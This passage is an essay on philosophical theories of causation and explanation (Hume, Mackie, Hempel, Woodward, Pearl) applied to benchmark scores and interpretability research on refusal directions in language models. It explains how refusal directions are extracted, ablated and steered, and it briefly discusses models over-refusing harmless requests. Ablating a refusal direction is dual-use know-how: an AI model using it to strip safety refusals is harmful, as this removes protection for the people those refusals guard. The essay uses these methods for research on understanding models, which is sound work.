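# Regularity and causal explanation in model evaluations and interpretability

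## What benchmark scores and features are, and the question about them

Researchers study what language models do in two main ways. In model evaluation, they give a model a set of prompts or tasks and score what it writes. A standardised set is called a benchmark. In interpretability, they examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer and try to work out which ones matter and what they represent. Either kind of work may show only that two things occur together, or it may identify what produces the behaviour. Philosophers have debated this distinction since the eighteenth century, and it determines how much researchers can infer from a score or an internal measurement about a model's behaviour in other situations.

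A chat model that has learned to turn down dangerous requests might refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests in a test. Someone who records the model's internal numbers during the test might find a pattern among them, called a "direction", whose value is high whenever the model refuses and low when it complies. These figures are invented but realistic. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that chat models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful instructions in a benchmark, and describes a method for extracting one such direction from each model.

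Both findings have a modest reading and a causal one. The modest reading is that refusals go with requests of the kind on this list and with high values of the direction. A pattern like this, in which one kind of event or measurement goes with another for whatever reason, is a regularity. The causal reading is that the harmfulness of a request causes the refusal, and that the direction is part of the mechanism that produces it.

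The difference matters when someone writes a new prompt. Suppose the 100 requests all use blunt words such as "bomb", "malware" and "steal". A model that reacted only to those words could also score 95, but it would answer the same requests if they were reworded politely or written in another language. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tests the change of language by pairing 100 harmful English requests with Somali versions.

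Whether the direction causes refusals also matters when someone tries to fix the model. Suppose the model also refuses harmless questions, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and an engineer tries to fix this by reducing activation along the direction. If the direction helps produce refusals, the model will refuse less often. But the word "kill" may instead raise activation along the direction and trigger the refusal by a separate route. The word is then a common cause of both, and reducing the activation won't affect the refusals.

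### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains this design step by step. The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, and a stack of layers then revises these lists in turn. Every number the model computes along the way is called an activation. The model computes activations using weights, which are numbers that are set in training and stay the same for every prompt. After the last layer, a final table of weights converts the last token's list into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities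 that add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A refusal is a run of tokens such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", and it starts when "Sorry" gets a high probability at the end of the prompt.

Interpretability researchers call the running list at each position the residual stream, because each layer adds to the list and never overwrites it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the list $x^{l}$ after layer $l$ is

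$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l} + \text{FFN}^{l}$$

where the two added terms come from the layer's attention heads and from its feedforward block. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, takes the weighted sum of the lists at those positions, multiplies the sum by its own weights and adds the result to the stream at the current position. This is how a word early in a prompt can affect the first word of the answer. The feedforward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the list by a matrix and puts each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function; the units that carry these numbers are the neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed list of its own to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Since everything enters by addition, the score for "Sorry" splits exactly into a sum of direct contributions,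 one from each head, each feedforward block and the original embedding. Ferrando and colleagues point out how useful this is for locating the parts behind a prediction, though a direct contribution leaves out whatever a part does by changing the input to later layers.

A behavioural evaluation scores only a model's outputs. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), distinguishes the construct, which is the concept or capability an evaluation is meant to measure, from the protocol, which covers the choice of items, the prompt format, the way of querying the model and the scoring. Construct validity is whether the test measures that concept or capability, and external validity is whether its results carry over to real conditions. Both are in question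 for the refusal test. A model that refused everything would score 100 out of 100, which is why some benchmarks pair unsafe prompts with safe ones. The scoring also needs a judge, often another language model. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), different judges agreed almost perfectly on how often models refused harmless requests (a correlation of 0.990) but poorly on borderline cases of compliance with harmful ones (0.356). Even a test that measured refusal perfectly would not show what in the prompts the refusals depend on.

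### Features, and the methods for finding and testing them

A feature is a direction or a single unit in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for a property of the input or the task. A direction is a weighted combination of many entries in the list of activations. Researchers look for directions because single neurons are often hard to label. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that might respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) obtains a refusal direction by averaging the activations at one position over prompts that call for a refusal and subtracting their average over benign prompts. The difference, scaled to length one, is a list $r$, and the value of the direction on a new prompt with activations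 $x$ is the dot product $x \cdot r$.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "feature". Sometimes the word means the thing inside the model, which philosophers call the vehicle, and sometimes it means the property in the world that the thing stands for, which they call its content. The subtraction above produces a vehicle. Calling it "the refusal direction" or "the harmfulness direction" assigns it a content, and that requires further evidence. A common shortcut is to name a feature after what the texts on which it is most active have in common, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that this explains the feature's activity only by correlation.

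Two standard methods observe a model without disturbing it. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from the model's activations, such as whether the model is about to refuse. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are candidate features, and researchers can find them without first deciding what to look for.

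Other methods change part of the model's computation and observe the effect on its output. Ablation removes a component's contribution or fixes it at a neutral value. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to shift the behaviour. Joad and colleagues write steering as $x' = x + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and ablation of a direction as $x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r$. For example, let $x = (5, 0)$ and $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, so that the value along the direction, $x \cdot r$, is 3. Ablation gives $(3.2, -2.4)$, which reduces that value to 0, while steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(6.2, 1.6)$, which raises it to 5. Both edits change both coordinates of $x$, which can be a serious problem when the coordinates carry other information. An intervention in the strict sense can affect the outcome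 only through the variable it targets, so whether an edit qualifies has to be checked case by case.

### Why access to the weights does not settle the question

It is somewhat odd to ask what causes a neural network to do anything. Doctors and economists dispute causes because they cannot see all of the machinery or run history twice, but anyone who holds a model's files has every weight and can rerun every step with any number changed. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) stresses this advantage over the study of the brain. Mueller and colleagues argue that the network's computation graph, the full chart of which number feeds into which, is by definition the complete causal graph from input to output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that a record of all the steps on one prompt even amounts to a formal proof that this input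 gives this output. At the level of arithmetic, then, the 95 refusals are fully explained.

But people can't answer their questions about a model from the arithmetic alone. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* lists some of these questions: whether the model is robust to certain inputs, whether it treats groups fairly, and whether it is safe to deploy. A record of one run covers only one prompt, so it can't establish a claim about harmful requests in general, which include prompts nobody has written yet. The record also doesn't show which groups of numbers are meaningful. A list of 4,096 activations has $2^{4096} - 1$ non-empty subsets, and the space of their possible values has infinitely many directions. Someone has to propose that a particular direction at a particular position is the one that matters, and that "harmfulness" is the right name for it.

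The question is which higher-level description names a real cause. The Stanford researchers use a network that adds three numbers without error. It might add the first two and then the third, or work in some other way, and its answers would be the same. A list of correct sums therefore cannot confirm that the network adds the first two numbers first, which is a claim about causes inside it. A direction along which activation is high when a model deceives someone raises a similar question. It might track an aim to mislead, the falsity of a sentence, or just the style of fiction.

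In the refusal test, the two competing labels are "harmful" and "refused". If we add 100 harmless requests, all of which the model answers, the labels agree on 195 of the 200 prompts. Only the five harmful requests that the model answered can show which label fits. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues looked for such mismatches, both harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful. They grouped by whether the model went on to refuse at a later position, the last token of the whole prompt, which follows some formatting tokens.

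Zhao and colleagues then steered models along each direction while asking them whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than push a model towards refusing. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because simply pushing a model towards refusing would also make "No" more likely.

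Separating harm from refusal does not settle what refusals depend on. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model refuses because of toxicity itself or because of surface signs that often accompany it, such as the mention of particular demographic groups. They expect only the former to generalise safely. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm or on the broader set of activations that separate moral from neutral texts. In OLMo-3, he swapped increasingly large portions of the broader set between requests in 42 matched pairs. The effect on the model's moral judgments kept growing, but the effect on refusals levelled off at what a single harm direction could achieve. A less thorough check on Llama suggested that its refusals depend on broad moral content, so the answer may differ between models.

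"Refusal" may not name one thing either. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, which ranged from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless. An engineer who only wanted to control how often the model refuses could treat the directions as interchangeable, but someone who wanted to know why it had refused a particular request could not.

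Williams and colleagues would add that searching for the one true description may be a mistake, because mechanisms are nested in levels and different purposes call for different levels. That seems right, since accounts in terms of attention heads and of harmfulness can both be true of the same refusal. But it does not settle which account to accept when two conflict. "The model reacts to harm" and "the model reacts to alarming words" cannot both be the whole explanation, because they predict different answers to a politely worded request for a bomb recipe.

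Published papers often leave unclear which kind of claim they make. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study that compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. The comparison used a scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Calling such a reading too strong assumes that a cause is more than a reliable pattern. This assumption is denied by the tradition that goes back to David Hume, who defined a cause in terms of events of one kind always following events of another.

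## Regularity accounts of causation and explanation

In *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume asked what people have in mind when they think that one event had to follow another. He held that every idea comes from some experience, so he looked for the experience behind this one. Someone who watches one billiard ball strike another sees the contact and then the second ball's movement, but nothing that forces the ball to move. After many such collisions, the observer expects the movement, and Hume concluded that the idea of necessity comes from this expectation.

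His definition of a cause therefore leaves out power and force. A cause is "an object precedent and contiguous to another", where all objects like the first stand in the same relations to objects like the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) restates this as three conditions. A particular event $c$, of kind $C$, causes an event $e$, of kind $E$, if and only if

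1. $c$ is next to $e$ in space and time, directly or through a chain of events between them (contiguity);
2. $c$ happens before $e$ (precedence);
3. an event of kind $E$ follows every event of kind $C$ (constant conjunction).

On this account, people can discover causes by observation alone, without believing in anything hidden behind the pattern. But under the third condition, a single exception refutes a causal claim. If a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, then by this definition harmfulness doesn't cause refusal, because refusal doesn't always follow.

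Scholars dispute whether this was Hume's whole view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* describes three readings. Reductionists take him to mean that causation in the world is only constant conjunction. Sceptics take him to mean that nobody can justify a causal claim that goes beyond past experience. Realists such as Galen Strawson think he was describing only what people can know of causation, and believed there was more to it. Hume gave a second definition, based on the mind's habit of passing from one idea to the other, and complained that both definitions relied on things foreign to the cause. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the reductionist reading.

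In 1748 Hume restated his definition of a cause and added, "in other words", that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Andreas and Günther (2024), in *A Regularity Theory of Causation*, trace regularity theories to the definition and counterfactual theories to the added clause. Counterfactual theories define causes by what would have happened without them. The definition and the added clause are not equivalent. A rooster may crow before every sunrise, but the sun would still rise if the rooster stayed silent.

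### Difficulties for the simple account

The cock's crow is one regularity without causation, and common causes produce many more. Night has followed day throughout human history, but day doesn't cause night, because the earth's rotation produces both. On the surface of the sun, there would be day with no night after it. Bertrand Russell gave the example of factory hooters in Manchester that sound at the end of the working day, just before workers in London go home. The Londoners reliably leave after the hooters sound, but they are responding to the time, not the hooters.

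Causation also seems to occur without regularity. A giant meteor presumably killed the dinosaurs, but the next one won't, because dinosaurs are already extinct. A defender of Hume could redescribe the case and say that giant meteors regularly wipe out large land animals. But then whether this meteor killed the dinosaurs depends on how we sort events into kinds and, strangely, on what other meteors did elsewhere.

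Sorting events into kinds is itself difficult, because any two events are alike in some respects and Hume's definition doesn't specify which respects count. Nelson Goodman invented the property "grue" to show this. A thing is grue if it is green and someone has examined it before a chosen date, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two regularities predict different colors for the rest. The refusal test in which every harmful request uses blunt words has the same problem, because its results fit a regularity about harm and a regularity about blunt wording equally well.

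### Laws and combinations of conditions

In his *System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill identified the cause of an event with the full set of its conditions, including factors that must be present and factors that must be absent. A struck match lights only if its head is dry and there is oxygen, and none of these conditions is enough alone. This view accounts for many exceptions to simple regularities. For example, if a model refuses a harmful request only when the request isn't presented as fiction, harm is part of the cause of refusal even though some harmful requests succeed.

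Mill also required the regularity to be a law of nature, which was meant to exclude the cock and the sunrise. But a regularity theorist can't define a law as a regularity that some force maintains, since Hume's account leaves out such forces. Mill's answer, which Frank Ramsey and David Lewis developed, is now called the best-system account. Suppose we knew all the particular facts and wanted to organise them into a deductive system, with a few axioms from which the rest follow. Adding axioms can make the system stronger, meaning that it tells us more, but also makes it less simple. According to Lewis, a generalisation is a law if and only if it is an axiom or theorem of every true system that strikes the best balance between simplicity and strength.

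One objection is that the best balance depends partly on what people find simple, so the world alone doesn't determine which regularities are laws. Simplicity also depends on vocabulary, and a language with "grue" as a basic word would favour different axioms. Lewis replied that some properties are natural, meaning they mark real similarities between things, but he left naturalness undefined.

A worse problem for a theory of causation is that the best-system account also counts theorems as laws. Suppose it is a law that a certain condition always produces two effects, and also a law that nothing else produces the first. Then whenever the first effect occurs, so does the second. This regularity is a theorem of the system, so it is also a law. The account can therefore dismiss accidental patterns, but it may still count a regularity between joint effects of a common cause as a law.

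J. L. Mackie, writing in the 1960s and 1970s, gave Mill's idea a more exact logical form. A house may burn down because of a short circuit, together with oxygen and the lack of a sprinkler. It may also burn down because of an arsonist with petrol, again together with oxygen. Each cluster of conditions is sufficient for the fire, but none is necessary, because another could have done the job. In the simplest case this gives

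$$(C_1 \land C_2) \lor D_1 \leftrightarrow E$$

where $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or" and $\leftrightarrow$ means "if and only if". Here $C_1$ is an *insufficient* but *non-redundant* part of a condition, $C_1 \land C_2$, that is *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for $E$. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition. He held that a factor causes an effect on a particular occasion if it is at least an INUS condition for the effect and every other member of its cluster is present. "At least" covers simpler cases, such as a factor that is sufficient by itself.

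Mackie judged causes against a background he called the causal field, which contains whatever the person asking takes for granted. Someone who asks why a house burned down takes the house's existence for granted. Similarly, someone who asks why a model refused one prompt and answered another takes the model's weights for granted and wants to know which difference between the prompts explains the responses.

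### A probe reading that passes for a cause

Mackie's theory still mistakes some joint effects for causes, and a probe makes this easy to see. Suppose that a researcher trains a probe to detect whether a model represents a request as harmful. The probe is a separate program that copies activations out of the model, and nothing it computes goes back in. There are five factors:

- $C$: the model's representation of harmfulness is active.
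- $A$: the probe reads "harmful".
- $B$: the model refuses.
- $D$: the prompt contains a phrase such as "kill a process", which sets off the probe whether or not the request is harmful.
- $E$: the operator has told the model to decline the topic, for instance tax advice.

Suppose also that the causes work without exception. The probe reads "harmful" exactly when $C$ or $D$ is present, and the model refuses exactly when $C$ or $E$ is present. Real models are less tidy, but the tidy case gives the regularity theory its best chance. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, there are eight possible cases:

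| Case | C | D | E | A (probe) | B (refusal) | A and not D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Consider a prompt for which the probe reads "harmful" although the prompt contains no phrase like "kill a process". Something must have set off the probe, and with $D$ absent it can only have been $C$. Since $C$ always produces a refusal, the model refuses. So "$A$ and not $D$" is sufficient for $B$, as cases 3 and 4 confirm. Neither part is sufficient alone: in case 6 the probe reads "harmful" and the model complies, and in case 8 the phrase is absent and the model also complies. We can therefore write

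$$(A \land \neg D) \lor C \lor E \leftrightarrow B$$

where $\neg$ means "not". This is true in all eight cases, and $A$ is an INUS condition for $B$. In case 4, an ordinary harmful request, Mackie's theory counts the probe reading as a cause of the refusal. That is plainly wrong, since the model would have refused with the probe switched off. Precedence doesn't help either, because the probe can read an early layer and deliver its result before the model produces its first word.

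Mackie recognised the problem in the case of the Manchester hooters, which has the same logical structure, and concluded that his theory was at best incomplete. He proposed adding that a cause must be prior to its effect, roughly in the sense that an agent could have prevented the effect by preventing the cause. Silencing the Manchester hooters would not keep anyone at work in London. This condition is close to the interventionist account, and a theory that includes it no longer defines causation by regularities alone.

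Baumgartner, in *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, argues that Mackie gave up on regularity theories too soon. Philosophers had long known that sufficient conditions can contain redundant parts. If striking a dry match in oxygen is sufficient to light it, so is striking it in oxygen while singing. C. D. Broad proposed in 1930 to remove every part that a condition can lose while staying sufficient. Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May saw in 2001 that necessary conditions can contain redundant parts too. If every refusal involves $C$ or $E$, then every refusal also involves $C$ or $E$ or any other factor we add to the list. They therefore required the list of alternatives to be minimal as well, so that dropping any alternative would leave some instance of the effect uncovered.

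In the probe example, dropping $E$ from the formula leaves the refusals in cases 5 and 7 uncovered. Dropping $C$ leaves case 2 uncovered. But dropping "$A$ and not $D$" leaves nothing uncovered, because $C$ is present whenever that condition holds. What remains is

$$C \lor E \leftrightarrow B$$

and the probe reading is no longer a cause. This is a real achievement, since it uses nothing but records of which factors occurred together.

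The pruning works only if $C$ is among the factors considered, however. A researcher who has recorded the probe reading, the phrase and the operator's instruction, but who doesn't know about the representation, can account for every refusal except the one in case 2. Baumgartner handles this stage with a placeholder, $Y$, for causes that nobody has found yet:

$$(A \land \neg D) \lor E \lor Y \leftrightarrow B$$

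Here the probe reading is in the formula and looks like a cause until the discovery of $C$ makes it redundant. Baumgartner therefore counts a factor as a direct cause only if it stays in the minimal formula no matter how many other factors we add. This condition seems right, but no finite set of measurements can establish that a factor meets it.

The choice of prompts also matters. Suppose the test set lacks case 2, a harmful request that contains "kill a process" and that no operator instruction covers. Then "$A$ and not $D$, or $E$" fits every refusal in the data without a placeholder, and the researcher has no sign that anything is missing. Adding $C$ to the records would not help, because two minimal formulas would fit equally well, one with the representation and one with the probe reading. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to write the missing prompt, for example a request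 to kill an antivirus process so that malware can run.

A perfect probe makes the problem worse, because if only $C$ ever sets it off, $A$ and $C$ are present in exactly the same cases, and no additional prompts could show which of them belongs in the formula. Baumgartner accepts that perfectly correlated factors cannot be interpreted causally, and requires at least two alternative causes for each effect. Andreas and Günther grant that this requirement seems to hold in our world, but object that a theory of causation should also cover conceivable cases in which an event has only one possible cause.

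They raised a harder problem in 2024, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports as a dilemma for Baumgartner's theory and their own. A theory of causation is reductive if it defines causation entirely in non-causal terms, which has been the aim since Hume. According to the dilemma, these theories can be reductive or apply to the standard test cases, but not both.

A house with mains electricity and a standby generator illustrates a problem for reductive regularity theories. The generator starts only when the mains fails, so the lamp is lit if and only if the mains is on or the generator is ready. On an ordinary evening both conditions hold, and the formula treats them alike, although only the mains is lighting the lamp. To distinguish them, the description has to include intermediate steps, such as the current from the mains and the fact that the generator isn't running. But in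 a complete description the current from the mains has only one cause, the mains being on. Each therefore occurs if and only if the other does, and this regularity doesn't show which causes which. Another cause of the current would reveal the direction, but a complete description has no other cause to add. The theorist could instead stipulate the direction, but then the theory would no longer reduce causation to regularities.

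### Explanation by laws

Regularities also play a role in theories of explanation. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass heats first and expands, which makes more room for the mercury. The mercury then heats up and expands more than the glass. Both the drop and the rise follow from the laws of heat conduction and thermal expansion, together with the facts about the thermometer.

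In the covering-law model, also called the deductive-nomological model, we explain an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions. The statement of the event must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include a law that the deduction needs, be testable by experiment or observation, and be true. Hempel and Oppenheim hold that prediction has the same form as explanation and differs only in whether we know of the event before we make the deduction. Like Hume, they take the particular facts to cause the event in the sense that events of this kind regularly follow facts of that kind.

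The best-known counterexample is a flagpole and its shadow. If a pole has height $h$ and the sun stands at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, the length of the shadow is

$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

When the sun is about 26.6 degrees above the horizon, $\tan\theta$ is about 0.5, so we can deduce that a 10-metre pole casts a 20-metre shadow. This deduction explains the length of the shadow. But we can also rearrange the equation as $h = s \tan\theta$ and deduce from the 20-metre shadow that the pole is 10 metres high. The second deduction uses the same law of optics and meets all four conditions, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that high, though a builder's decision might.

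The covering-law model also counts some arguments with irrelevant premises as explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives Wesley Salmon's example of John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does this gets pregnant, so it follows that Jones won't, but the pills aren't the reason. Salmon concluded that an explanation has to cite causes. The pole causes the shadow, not the reverse, and the pills don't prevent Jones from getting pregnant. A defender of the covering-law model can't simply adopt this conclusion, because the model was meant to rest on a regularity account of causation, and the regularities are present in both examples.

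The probe example combines the flagpole problem with the common cause problem. Suppose it is a law that the model refuses whenever the probe reads "harmful" and the prompt contains no phrase like "kill a process". If a particular prompt meets both conditions, it follows that the model refuses. This deduction can be used to predict refusals, at least while the regularity holds. But it does not explain the refusal, because the probe reading plays no part in producing it. Hempel and Oppenheim were wrong to treat a successful prediction as an explanation given before the event.

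The generalisation about the probe holds because of how the model and the probe work, so it is not an accident. Someone might still object that it is not a law. Hempel distinguished laws from accidents, such as the fact (if it was one) that every member of the Greensbury School Board in 1964 was bald, but he never found a satisfactory criterion for the distinction.

Benchmark scores are statistical, so explanations based on them fit Hempel's inductive-statistical account, on which we explain an event by showing that it was highly probable given a statistical law. If a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests, and a new request is harmful, then a refusal was to be expected. This explanation does little more than restate the score. The account also cannot explain why the model answered the other 5 per cent, because those answers were improbable, and a safety researcher would most want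 to explain them.

Salmon at first tried to do better with probabilities alone. On his statistical-relevance model, an explanation lists the factors that change the probability of the outcome. This rules out John Jones's pills as an explanation, because the probability of pregnancy among men is zero with or without them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that different causal structures can produce the same pattern of probabilities. If $C$ causes both $A$ and $B$, then $A$ and $B$ are correlated, but $A$ tells us nothing more about $B$ once we know $C$. The same is true if $A$ causes $C$ and $C$ causes $B$. The probabilities therefore can't show whether $A$ is a cause of $B$ or just another effect of $C$.

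White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) apply this to machine learning in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, arguing that an explanation of a system's output has to state its causes. In their example, a bank's system rejects Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, and would have accepted him at $35,000. From that fact alone, we can't tell whether the system ignores income below exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. They still want a generalisation, in the form of an equation that relates the output to its direct causes and holds when someone changes those causes. The flagpole equation fails this test when the shadow's length is used to explain the pole's height, because lengthening the shadow with a lower lamp does not make the pole taller.

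## Interventionist and mechanistic accounts

The interventionist account of causation starts from asymmetries like the one between the flagpole and its shadow. The philosopher James Woodward developed the account in *Making Things Happen* (2003) and explains it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability*. On the simplest version of the account, $X$ causes $Y$ if and only if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. Here $X$ and $Y$ are variables, such as the height of a pole or whether a model refuses.

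The definition concerns what would happen under an intervention, so nobody has to carry one out. We can say that the moon's gravity causes the tides even though no one can move the moon, because Newton's theory predicts how the tides would differ if its pull were weaker. Observational data can also support a causal claim, which Woodward takes to be a claim about what an intervention would do.

### What counts as an intervention

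Some deliberate changes are not interventions. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that $A$ causes $B$ if bringing about $A$ would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about $B$. Woodward gives two kinds of case that are problems for this account. A barometer falls before storms because low air pressure causes both. Suppose an experimenter freely moves the needle by hand, but checks the real pressure first and sets the needle to match. The readings will still correlate with storms, though the needle has no influence on the weather. Or suppose a doctor gives patients a drug that has no effect of its own, and they recover because being treated raises their hopes.

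Woodward therefore sets four conditions that an intervention $I$ on $X$ must meet to show whether $X$ causes $Y$. In the network version below, $X$ is the value of a model's activations along a refusal direction, $Y$ is whether the model refuses, and $I$ is a researcher's edit.

1. $I$ is the only cause of $X$, so the usual causes of $X$ no longer affect it. In the network, the edit overwrites the value along the direction, whatever the prompt.
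2. $I$ does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$. The edit changes refusals only by changing the value along the direction, and not by making the model lose track of the topic, for instance.
3. $I$ is not itself an effect of something that influences $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$. The researcher does not edit only the runs with bluntly worded prompts, since blunt wording may affect refusals in other ways.
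4. $I$ leaves all other causes of $Y$ as they were, except those that lie between $X$ and $Y$. The edited and unedited runs have the same prompt, the same operator's instructions and the same random numbers for picking tokens.

Testing causes by intervention is in some ways much easier with a network than with people. A patient goes through an illness only once, so medical researchers assign treatments at random to keep the choice of treatment independent of other factors. With a network, a researcher can run each prompt twice, with and without the edit. Because the prompt is the same in both runs, it can't explain a difference in the output.

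Ablating a direction gives the researcher full control of $X$ because it sets the value to zero on every prompt, whereas steering only adds a fixed amount to whatever value the prompt produced. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines call changes like steering soft interventions. Woodward's example is an experiment that gives people random amounts of extra income on top of their wages. Soft interventions can still reveal effects, as long as the amount added doesn't depend on the usual causes of $X$.

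The hardest condition to meet is that the change affect the outcome only through $X$. Philosophers call a change that violates this condition fat-handed, like a thick finger that presses two keys at once. The doctor's treatment was fat-handed because it affected recovery through the patients' hopes. The usual remedy is to give other patients a placebo, so that both groups have the same hopes and only the drug differs.

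Edits to activations can be fat-handed for a simple geometric reason. Suppose a researcher steers along a direction $r$ with strength $\alpha$, and $s$ is another direction that matters for the output, also of length one. The value along $s$ becomes

$$(x + \alpha r) \cdot s = x \cdot s + \alpha\,(r \cdot s)$$

If the directions are perpendicular, $r \cdot s$ is 0 and the value along $s$ stays the same. But the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues computed were not perpendicular. With $\alpha = 2$ and a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is typical of those directions, steering along $r$ also raises the value along $s$ by 1. If the model then refuses more often, the researcher can't tell which of the two values caused the increase.

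Adding $2(r - 0.5s)$ instead avoids this problem, because it raises the value along $r$ by 1.5 and leaves the value along $s$ unchanged. However, this correction only protects properties for which the researcher has already found a direction. Joshi and colleagues warn more generally that an edit can change how the rest of the network processes the edited variable, so that the result partly reflects where a patch came from or how strongly the researcher applied it. Some edits to real models have worked by routes that the models do not normally use.

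An intervention must also be possible, in the sense that we have a coherent idea of what the change would be. Woodward doubts that being a kitten causes an animal to be warm-blooded, because we have no idea what it would be to change that animal into a lizard. It would be clearer to name genes and biochemical pathways, which we know how to alter. Alexander Reutlinger objected in 2012 that the notion of an intervention is unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, he thinks it is enough to imagine $X$ set to another value, by a small miracle if necessary.

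The dispute hardly matters for activations, since a programmer can set any of them to any number. It matters more for prompts, because nobody can change whether a request is harmful without rewriting it, and there are many ways to rewrite it. Replacing "bomb" with "shed" changes the topic as well as the harm, while adding that the writer works in bomb disposal changes the apparent purpose. The claim that harmfulness causes refusals is therefore vague until someone specifies which change they mean.

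### Observing a low reading and producing one

The barometer shows how far apart observation and intervention can be. Suppose that air pressure is low on 30 per cent of days, that storms follow on 90 per cent of those days and on 10 per cent of the others, and that the barometer is always accurate. In 100 days there will be about 30 low readings, followed by 27 storms, and 70 high readings, followed by 7 storms. So

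$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading}) = \frac{27}{30} = 0.90$$

Now suppose someone holds the needle at "low" every day. Judea Pearl writes this as $do(\text{low reading})$ to distinguish it from merely observing a low reading. The needle no longer depends on the pressure, but the pressure is still low on 30 per cent of days and storms still depend on it:

$$P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low reading})) = 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

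Holding the needle at "high" also gives a storm probability of 0.34. The observed readings separate days with a 90 per cent chance of a storm from days with a 10 per cent chance, but moving the needle does not change the chance of a storm. The barometer is therefore useful for deciding whether to take an umbrella, but not for preventing storms.

The calculation of 0.34 relies on knowing that air pressure moves the needle and causes the storms, and that the needle affects neither the pressure nor the storms. The records of readings and storms aren't enough, because the same records could have arisen if needles did cause storms, and then holding the needle at "low" would bring storms on 90 per cent of days. Someone who didn't know these causal relations would have to move the needle and record how often storms followed.

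An intervention can therefore separate factors that always occur together, such as a model's representation of harmfulness and the reading of a perfect probe. Overwriting the probe's reading will leave the model's refusals unchanged. If overwriting the representation changes them, and the edit meets the four conditions, the representation is a cause of the refusals.

Pearl's general method is to write one equation for each variable, giving its value in terms of its direct causes. An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Let $H$ be how harmful a request is, $D$ the value along a direction in the model, and $R$ how strongly the model tends to refuse, with $U$ and $V$ for influences nobody has measured. One hypothesis is

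$$D = 2H + U, \qquad R = H + 3D + V$$

Substituting the equation for $D$ into the equation for $R$ gives

$$R = 7H + W, \qquad \text{where } W = 3U + V$$

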